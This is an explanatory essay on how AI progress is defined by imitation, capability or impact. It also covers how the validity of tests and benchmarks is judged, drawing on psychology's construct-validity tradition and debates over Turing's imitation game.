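# Defining AI progress by imitation, by capability or by impact, and which definitions serve forecasting and policy

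## What can a definition of AI progress count, and what is it for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. Researchers have never settled on one test of success. Since the 1950s they have judged machines by how well they pass for people, what they can do, and how much they change the world. The same machine can do well by one standard and badly by another. This disagreement has practical consequences, because forecasters now predict when "human-level" AI will arrive, regulators set rules that apply above a certain amount of computing, and two companies have reportedly written a definition of artificial general intelligence into a contract.

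Most current AI systems are *models*, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program does well on examples. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word of a text. An *agent* is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to take many steps towards a goal. Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The largest models take more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros.

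### Three families of definition

Under an *imitation-based* definition, AI succeeds when people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The best-known example is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Under a *capability-based* definition, success depends on what a system can do at a stated level and under stated conditions, regardless of its method. Under an *impact-based* definition, success depends on AI's effects on the world, such as changes in growth, employment or profit.

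Suppose a laboratory builds an agent that breaks into computer networks better than any human expert, but keeps it on a closed test network. Anyone talking to the agent would recognize it as a machine within a minute, so it fails under a definition based on imitation. It is superhuman under a definition based on capability, at least at one kind of work and on that network. It has had no impact yet, since no company has lost data to it and no security team has hired anyone in response.

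People who give these three verdicts can agree on every fact about the agent. The verdicts also change for different reasons. If the laboratory trained the agent in small talk for a month, the agent would get better at imitation but not at breaking into networks. If someone stole the agent and used it, its impact could go from nothing to very large in a week without any change to the software.

In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of a leading language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the people who argued about that report largely agreed on what the model did. They disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence, and more test results could not have settled that.

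The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, sorts 101 definitions of 69 terms differently, by whether they focus on the form of the system, the technical route to building it, its effects on society, or particular abilities that could do great harm. The last two groups correspond roughly to impact and capability. Terms for a system's form, such as "human-level AI", often mix capability with resemblance to people. Terms for a technical route, such as "whole-brain emulation", describe how developers might build advanced AI but don't specify what would count as success.

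### Humanlike and human-level

Much confusion comes from the similar terms *humanlike* and *human-level*. A system is humanlike if it behaves, or perhaps thinks, like a person. It is human-level at a task if it does the task as well as a person does, by whatever means. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but is not humanlike, while a chatbot that hesitates and makes spelling mistakes could be very humanlike and still get its sums wrong.

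Imitation-based definitions require a machine to be humanlike. Many capability-based definitions also mention humans, but only for comparison, as when a tester reports that an agent beats nine out of ten professionals. Such a score is a *human-referenced measure*, which uses human performance as the unit or the threshold but doesn't require the machine to act like a person. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction, holding that a general intelligence must cover the full range of problems that people can solve but need not solve them as people do.

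A system's level of performance is also separate from its breadth. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), pointed out that calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put sentences together. The term "human-level AI" therefore doesn't specify how many tasks the AI can do at that level or which humans it is compared with.

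### Where the main terms came from

John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their proposal set out a research programme but included no test for when the work would be done.

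The idea of *superintelligence* has a forerunner in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good observed that such a machine could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific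 community.

The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has two origins. Its earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain. Few people noticed the phrase. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wanted a book title less provocative than "Real AI", and their colleague Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and admits to doubts about the term, because he thinks no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means. The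 term spread anyway, and its meaning kept changing. By September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, many people were using the term for what Bostrom had called superintelligence.

Müller and Bostrom introduced the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) in a survey of AI experts that they ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those words would tie the questionnaire to particular camps, and "human-level" because it provoked resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should have specified what "most" meant, since most professions differ from the professions that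 most people work in.

Later surveys defined HLMI more strictly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told their 2,778 respondents that HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2012–13 survey had required only that machines handle most professions as well as humans do. HLMI now usually has the stricter meaning, so a date from the 2012–13 survey and a date from a recent one refer to different events.

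*Transformative AI* is the youngest of these terms and the only one defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to explain a philanthropic funder's priorities, and meant AI that matters on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up science enormously by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the economic view of machines back to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In 1965 he expected machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation, and discussed them in purely economic terms.

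### Concept, measure and threshold

The sentence "this model is dangerously good at hacking" combines a concept, a measure and a threshold. The *concept* is what the speaker means, in this case skill at cyberattack. The *measure* is a procedure that turns the concept into a result, such as recording the share of 40 practice networks that the model breaks into within a day. The *threshold* is the level on that measure that triggers a consequence. For example, the laboratory may not release the model if it breaks into more than 20 of the 40 networks.

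People can disagree about any one of these while agreeing about the other two. Whether finding a flaw in software counts as a cyberattack, or only using it does, is a question about the concept. Whether the practice networks resemble real ones, with defenders who notice and respond, is a question about the measure, which evidence can help answer. Whether 20 is too many depends mostly on how much risk people are willing to accept, which benchmarks don't measure.

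*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more detailed version of the first two steps, adapted from political science. It begins with a *background concept*, the whole loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition that connects the concept to things they can observe. From the definition they build instruments, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters, and use them to take measurements.

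Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". Researchers narrow it by choosing particular groups and listing patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They then choose who will count the patterns, such as linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers, and write guidelines for them. Wallach and colleagues see a practical benefit in keeping these steps separate, because people without technical training can then debate the definition directly. Those people would have trouble finding a choice that exists only inside a scoring program, let alone disputing it.

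The effect of a rule based on training compute depends heavily on the last step, setting the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three options. A threshold of 10^26 operations, then beyond existing models, would cover systems whose new abilities are hard to predict. A threshold of 10^25, then the level of the leading models, would cover some that might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but might burden many developers unnecessarily.

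Compute is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what worries regulators. Better data or a better design can make a model more capable with no extra compute. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a compute threshold only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a test of whether their risk is acceptable.

### Four uses of a definition

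The Institute for Law & AI suggests asking what a definition is for before asking whether it is right. It distinguishes three purposes: building AI, studying its effects and regulating it. In practice, definitions of AI progress are used for four purposes, each with different requirements.

A research goal has to give people a direction, but it can be vague about what counts as reaching it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A laboratory can work towards that goal for years without specifying which work counts or who will check whether the goal has been met.

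A forecast question needs stricter wording, including written conditions, known as resolution criteria, for deciding later which forecasters were right. It must also separate what is possible from what has happened, so Grace and colleagues added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to their definition of HLMI. Without it, one respondent might date the first machine that could replace surgeons and another the year in which hospitals stop employing them, and the average of the two answers would mean very little.

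The parties to a contract need a criterion they can verify even in a dispute over money. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites OpenAI's charter alongside press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI has achieved AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure profits, although the parties could still disagree about what "can generate" means. The same clause would be an odd research goal, because a middling chatbot with an excellent advertising business might satisfy it, while a system that made great discoveries would not if its owner gave them away.

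People use "AGI" to mean quite different things. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes another definition, in which the sign of AGI is 10% growth in the world economy. For its own discussion, METR uses the term to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months.

A legal trigger is the most demanding of the four. Developers need to know whether a duty applies to them, ideally before they release a model or even train it. A definition based on growth in the world economy could resolve a forecast years later, but would be useless for a duty to test a model before release. The Institute for Law & AI cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's requirements for a good legal definition: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.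 These requirements can conflict, because a precise number is easy to apply but soon goes out of date. Familiar words are also risky because courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may not be what experts meant.

Definitions written for older technologies have had both kinds of trouble. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which was meant to keep nuclear weapons out of space, had a problem with its wording. It banned placing such weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send warheads through space on a path that was not, strictly speaking, an orbit.

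## How can anyone tell whether a test measures what it claims to?

Suppose a model breaks into 25 of the 40 practice networks that a laboratory has built. The laboratory would like to treat this score as a measure of skill at cyberattack, but it could also reflect something else, such as how closely the networks resemble examples in the model's training data. Psychologists call such a skill a *construct*, meaning an unobserved property that a tester hopes to measure through a score. They have argued for about a century over how to tell whether a score reflects the right construct, and one of their early answers came from physics.

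### Defining a concept by its measurement

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", meaning the operations used to measure it. Length, for example, is whatever you find by laying a ruler along an object and counting the units. This view became known as *operationalism*, and a definition of this kind is called an *operational definition*.

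Bridgman had practical reasons for adopting operationalism, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke at those pressures. He had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could say what pressure he had reached. Einstein's special theory of relativity also deeply impressed him. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein asked how anyone would check. Bridgman thought that if physicists had asked this about all their concepts, they would not have needed a revolution in physics.

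Operationalism attracted psychologists even more than physicists. Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and his student Stanley Smith Stevens later became operationalism's most aggressive promoter in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since an animal's last meal. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but psychologists who disagree about what a rat feels can still agree on when it last ate and repeat each other's experiments.

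On a strict reading, every new test defines a new concept, and Bridgman accepted this. Astronomers can't lay a ruler to the moon, so they time a beam of light, and Bridgman held that this gives them a second concept of length. He let scientists use one word for both concepts if the two methods agreed wherever both would work, but he saw that as a convenience. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would then have endless concepts of length and temperature and no simple theory to connect them. In AI, there would be as many kinds of "reasoning" as there are reasoning benchmarks. If two of them ranked the same models in opposite orders, the results wouldn't conflict, because the benchmarks would be about different things.

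Strict operationalism also makes it pointless to ask whether a test is valid. If "intelligence" means the score on a certain test, that test measures intelligence by definition, even if it consists of measuring people's feet. Something close to this can happen when a benchmark becomes a standard. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language that relies on an automatic scoring tool. The tool has known biases, but so many developers use the benchmark that "toxic" has in practice come to mean whatever the tool marks as toxic.

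Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far. Chang defends a weaker version, in which measurement supplies part of a concept's meaning and is most useful when people extend the concept to new cases. His example is the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure temperatures inside kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and built a scale by assuming that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature. When he converted the scale to Fahrenheit, one of his furnaces measured 21,877 degrees.

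The chemist John Daniell could tell without a better thermometer that some of Wedgwood's figures were wrong. On Wedgwood's scale, silver melted at several times the temperature of red heat, but anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. People knew enough about fuel, fire and melting metal that "temperature" already meant something inside a kiln. Under Chang's version of operationalism, people who extend a concept should say which concrete procedures support the extension. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who applies a word like "intelligence", which people developed to describe one another, to a program.

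### Construct validity

By the 1950s, psychologists had two standard ways to check a test. They could compare its scores with an outside criterion, as when an employer checks whether scores on a block puzzle predict good work, or they could check that its questions fairly sampled a subject, as in a spelling test. Neither method works well for a property like anxiety, where the obvious criterion, a psychiatrist's rating, might be no better than the test.

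Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a third way to check whether a test measures what it claims to. The tester first sets out a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called these relations a *nomological network*, meaning a network of laws. The tester then checks the predictions that follow from the network. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

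They illustrated the method with a hypothetical test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two quantities rise together in perfect step, and at 0 neither helps to predict the other.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would hate to fail. X also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which should be related to ambition. Together, these results fit anxiety much better than ambition.

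On this view validity comes in degrees, and testers can sometimes put limits on it. Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of the variation in one that can be predicted from the other. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16% of what the creativity test reliably measures is something other than creativity, so creativity's share is at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for that share is 36%.

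A test can also become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to judge it. People originally accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. They later found that different observers got the same readings and that a given material always melted at about the same reading, and eventually a theory of moving molecules could explain why. Now, if a bath feels warmer than the thermometer reads, people trust the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl thought the same had happened with Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because its scores agreed with schoolteachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists asked what was misleading the teachers.

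### Separating a skill from the format of its test

A correlation between two tests can mislead if both use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) explains that a test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. The paper calls for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent evidence* shows that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. *Discriminant evidence* shows that tests of different traits don't agree too closely. Getting both requires measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

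When Campbell and Fiske did this with published data, the results were worse than they thought most psychologists would expect. In one study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected whether the children liked each other.

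Suppose a laboratory tests many AI models on cyber skill and general knowledge, using both multiple-choice questions and hands-on tasks. The hands-on task for cyber skill is to break into a practice network, and the one for general knowledge is to find and correct the errors in a set of reference articles. The correlations are as follows.

| Pair of tests (invented figures) | Correlation |
|---|---|
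| Same skill, different method | 0.45 |
| Different skill, same method | 0.80 |
| Different skill, different method | 0.35 |

The laboratory's multiple-choice cyber test correlates much more strongly with a multiple-choice quiz on general knowledge than with real hacking. If the laboratory looked only at the 0.45 correlation with real hacking, it might report that the test measures hacking moderately well.

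A little arithmetic shows how bad this is. Suppose each score is the sum of four independent parts: a general ability that helps on every test (G), the particular skill (S), facility with the method (M) and chance (E). Let each letter stand for that part's share of the variation between models, so that the four add up to 1. Two scores then correlate only through the parts they have in common:

- Tests that differ in both skill and method share only G, so G = 0.35.
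- Tests of the same skill by different methods share G + S = 0.45, so S = 0.10.
- Tests of different skills by the same method share G + M = 0.80, so M = 0.45.
- Chance accounts for the remaining 0.10.

Only a tenth of the variation in the cyber scores comes from cyber skill in particular, while nearly half comes from the test method. If the laboratory used the multiple-choice test to decide which models needed extra security, it would mostly pick out models that are good at multiple-choice tests.

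Campbell and Fiske recognized that what counts as "method" depends on what the tester wants to know. Scores on the hands-on tasks depend partly on persistence and skill with software tools. A tester interested only in knowledge of security flaws would want to remove both from the score, while someone worried about real attacks would want to keep them, because real attackers need them. The tester has to make that choice when defining the construct, because the correlations can't determine it.

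### Consequences and causes

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, broadened the idea of validity by arguing that it applies to how people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. A test might be valid for diagnosing a pupil's weak points but not for deciding who gets into university.

Messick described two faults that can occur in the same test. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of what it claims to measure, as a driving test would if it included only parking. It can also be too broad, so that something irrelevant affects the score. A science exam full of difficult prose gives falsely low scores to poor readers, and a reading exam gives falsely high scores to anyone who already knows the passage.

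Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, which remains controversial. He separated two sources of harm. If the science exam keeps good scientists with weak English out of university, the harm comes from a fault in the test. If an accurate test shows a real difference between groups and people suffer from how institutions respond, Messick called that a problem of social policy. The same distinction applies to AI. A laboratory needs a better test if a faulty one leads it to release a dangerous model, but if an accurate test triggers a rule that is too strict, legislators need to change the rule.

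In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defined validity much more simply than earlier theorists had. They held that a test is valid if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes the mercury rise. They thought earlier theorists had confused what validity is with how to check for it. Correlations are useful clues, but a test could have all the expected correlations and still measure something else. If all we know about intelligence is that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many other properties fit that description, including having had a comfortable childhood.

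This standard is hard to meet for AI, because nobody is sure that "reasoning" or "cyber skill" is a single property of a model. Each could be a convenient name for dozens of separate abilities. Cronbach and Meehl's approach is easier to apply for now, since researchers can gather evidence before they know what goes on inside the model. But Borsboom and colleagues' question is still worth asking about any single number that is supposed to measure general intelligence, because a set of scores can always be averaged, whether or not they reflect one property.

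### What AI benchmarks measure

These ideas reached AI research late. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought construct validity into the debate on algorithmic fairness in 2021. They argued that software often relies on measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and that much of the harm comes from a mismatch between the concept and its measure. In the same year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticized the habit of treating a few popular benchmarks as tests of general ability. Anyone can inspect a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule, but the claim that they represent an ability needs separate evidence.

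In 2025, Wallach and colleagues set out four steps in measurement, from a loose background concept to an explicit definition, then an instrument, and finally measurements. Researchers can validate the instrument only against the explicit definition. Branford and Kraft illustrate this with mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know whether a model will get the sums right in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it solves problems as people do. A set of test questions that serves the engineer well might be useless to the scientist.

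The largest survey so far of how often benchmark designers do this work is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522 by removing papers that were plainly off the subject. Human experts then kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one. Twenty-nine reviewers answered the same 21 questions about every paper.

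Of the papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either a disputed definition or none. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27% took some. Only 16% gave any estimate of uncertainty or ran a statistical test when comparing models, so in most papers readers could not tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

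The survey left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. And a paper that doesn't argue for its benchmark's validity may still describe a good benchmark. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, to be a generally valid test of school arithmetic. They doubted only its use as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

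In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmarks with a method adapted from Campbell and Fiske's. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical results, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark for something else should produce a different order.

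Often this did not happen. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often barely agreed at all. For three concepts that benchmarks test in different formats, Desai and colleagues estimated how much sharing a concept or a format made two rankings more similar. Format had about twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the only format difference they considered was whether another language model graded the answers, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished.

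Developers often report the benchmark BBQ as their only test of bias. It includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias. A developer could therefore improve a model's BBQ score by making it better at reasoning without making it less prejudiced.

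Some benchmarks passed. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests gave clearly different results from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones, as their designers intended. Desai and colleagues are cautious about the failures. Their method doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could explain why reasoning and knowledge look so alike. Low agreement can also be harmless if a concept has several parts. Doctors rate a newborn's health by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and the total is useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. A safety score might work the same way, but then its designers should present it as a summary of several things.

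### When the test-taker is a machine

A test that works well for people may measure something different in a machine. Psychologists already worry about this when they compare groups of people. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same amount of the construct have the same probability of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. The wordy science exam lacks this property, because a native speaker and a language learner who know equally well how a cell divides will get different marks.

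To check whether a test works the same way for two groups, testers match people from both groups on ability, usually by total score, and look for questions that one group finds unexpectedly hard. Messick called it a persistent empirical question whether scores keep their meaning from one population to another. Language models differ from the usual test-takers far more than any population he had in mind. About 38% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' survey nevertheless drew on human exams or other existing material.

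Exams written for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for language models. Exam writers don't ask the same question in several wordings, because a student who can answer one version can nearly always answer the rest, but models have often failed when someone rephrased a question. Writers of competition problems for students without calculators choose easy numbers, so a model's score on those problems may not show how it handles awkward ones. Examiners also assume that no student has memorized thousands of past papers, while a model may have seen the exam itself during training. Models did significantly worse on fresh questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because they had seen the original questions in training.

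Human exams also support conclusions about things they don't test. When someone passes a medical exam, we assume they can take a patient's history, notice inconsistencies in it and ask a colleague for help, because people who know that much medicine usually can. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, these associations are part of the network around the human score. A model could pass the same exam without any of these abilities, or with some that no doctor has, so testers would have to rebuild the network from evidence about models.

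Invariance matters much less if the test is a sample of the work itself. If someone needs a database query and the program writes a correct one, it doesn't matter that a program wrote it. Invariance matters again when someone uses the result to predict how the program will do on a different job.

Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's rule that a test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score. Critics suspect that some developers tailor their training closely to SWE-bench, a popular test of programming. To find out whether that matters, one could apply Gulliksen's rule and check whether the tailored models also get better at programming jobs that look nothing like SWE-bench.

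### Improving a concept and disputing one

All of this assumes that people can agree on what they want to measure. Sometimes they can reach agreement by improving the concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a particular purpose better. Zoologists did this with "fish", which once covered whales. The new concept has to be close enough to the old one, but more precise and more useful, so it doesn't have to match ordinary usage perfectly. An explication can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another, and it shouldn't be judged by whether it captures the word's true meaning.

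Other disputes may never end this way. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are *essentially contested*. Calling something a democracy is partly praise, so people with different values will keep using the word differently even when they agree on every fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several of the same features in "intelligence" and "general intelligence", though it leaves open whether they meet all of Gallie's conditions. Even a partial fit would help explain why more test results could not settle the 2023 dispute over "sparks" of general intelligence. But people who disagree about the word can still agree on a narrower definition for one purpose, such as a forecast or a safety rule, and then test whether a measure fits it.

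### Questions to ask of any measure

The following questions apply equally to an imitation game, a benchmark and an economic statistic.

- What is the construct, in words explicit enough that someone could disagree with them?
- Which parts of it does the test leave out?
- What else could raise or lower the score, such as the format, the grader or having seen the questions before?
- Do different methods of measuring the construct agree with one another, and do they agree better than tests of different things that share a method?
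- Does the score mean the same for this test-taker as it did for the people or models on whom testers first checked it?
- Is there one property that causes the scores, or does the number add up several?
- Does the score predict anything outside the test, and will it still do so once developers train for it?

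## What does passing an imitation test show?

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950, and for decades no program came close to winning it. But in a study published in May 2026, judges who chatted with a person and a language model at the same time picked the model as the human in 73% of games. How much this result shows about the model depends on what the game measures.

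### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, it should be found by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper a man plays against the machine, and most people now understand the game as a contest between a machine and a person who both try to seem human.

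In Turing's test, the players type their answers, so a machine's appearance and voice don't count against it. The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the player declines), a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing knew that fast, accurate arithmetic could reveal a machine, just as slow arithmetic would reveal a man pretending to be one.

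Turing also believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the right player after five minutes, which means the machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. He offered the 30% figure only as a prediction, though many people have since treated it as the pass mark.

### Whether Turing meant a definition

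In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) describes Turing's imitation game as an operational definition of intelligence. Blay Whitby denies that Turing intended one in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*. Whitby says that Turing wrote of a "game" and that later commentators turned it into a "test", though Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing did call it a test at least once.

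Turing's argument supports Whitby better than Turing's vocabulary does. Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. So winning the game shows something about a machine, but a machine might think and still lose. Under a strict operational definition like Bridgman's, a machine that lost would not be thinking.

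Turing's tone may also have been lighter than later readers assumed. Turing's student Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle" (quoted in Copeland, 2004, *The Essential Turing*). Gandy regarded the paper as propaganda to get computing taken seriously, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, a report in Communications of the ACM on a London meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary.

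### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an imitation test without thinking. Its programmers fix a maximum length for the conversation, list every message an interrogator might send first, and write a sensible reply to each. They do the same for every message that might come next, up to the maximum length. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and sends the stored reply, so any intelligence in the answers belongs to the programmers.

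Nobody could build this machine. Suppose an interrogator can choose from a million sensible messages at each turn and sends 14 messages. The table would then need 10^84 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers can come from something with no intelligence.

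Maudlin is right that the table's size doesn't matter for defining intelligence, because a table of any size that could pass would prove that passing and being intelligent are different things. But size matters a great deal when weighing evidence about a real program. A program that copes with long, unpredictable conversations can't have stored them all, so it must work out many of its replies from something far more compact. Whether or not that process counts as thinking, it differs from looking up stored replies, which is all Block's table does. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system need not be enormous, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

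### Questions that need a human life

Robert French worried instead that the test is too hard. In *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), he argued that no computer could pass a rigorous version unless it had experienced the world as people do. An interrogator could expose a computer that had not by asking *subcognitive* questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. One of his examples is to ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. English speakers have a feeling about this without being taught, and a machine with a different history might not share it. French thought such questions could even reveal differences between bodies.

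If French is right, the game is a bad test of intelligence in general, since a very intelligent machine whose experience differed from a human's would fail it. Language models complicate the argument because they are trained on an enormous amount of text by people who had bodies and childhoods. The evidence so far is mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. The climbers knew what to ask, but most interrogators lack comparable expertise.

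### The test as a goal for research

The computer scientists Hayes and Ford raised a more practical objection in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They argued that imitation was a poor target for their field and compared it to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. For centuries people had tried to build flying machines that resembled birds. This made sense while nobody understood flight, but progress came when engineers stopped copying birds. Hayes and Ford thought the most useful programs are valuable because they are unlike people. A tax program, for example, is useful because it is faster and more accurate than a person.

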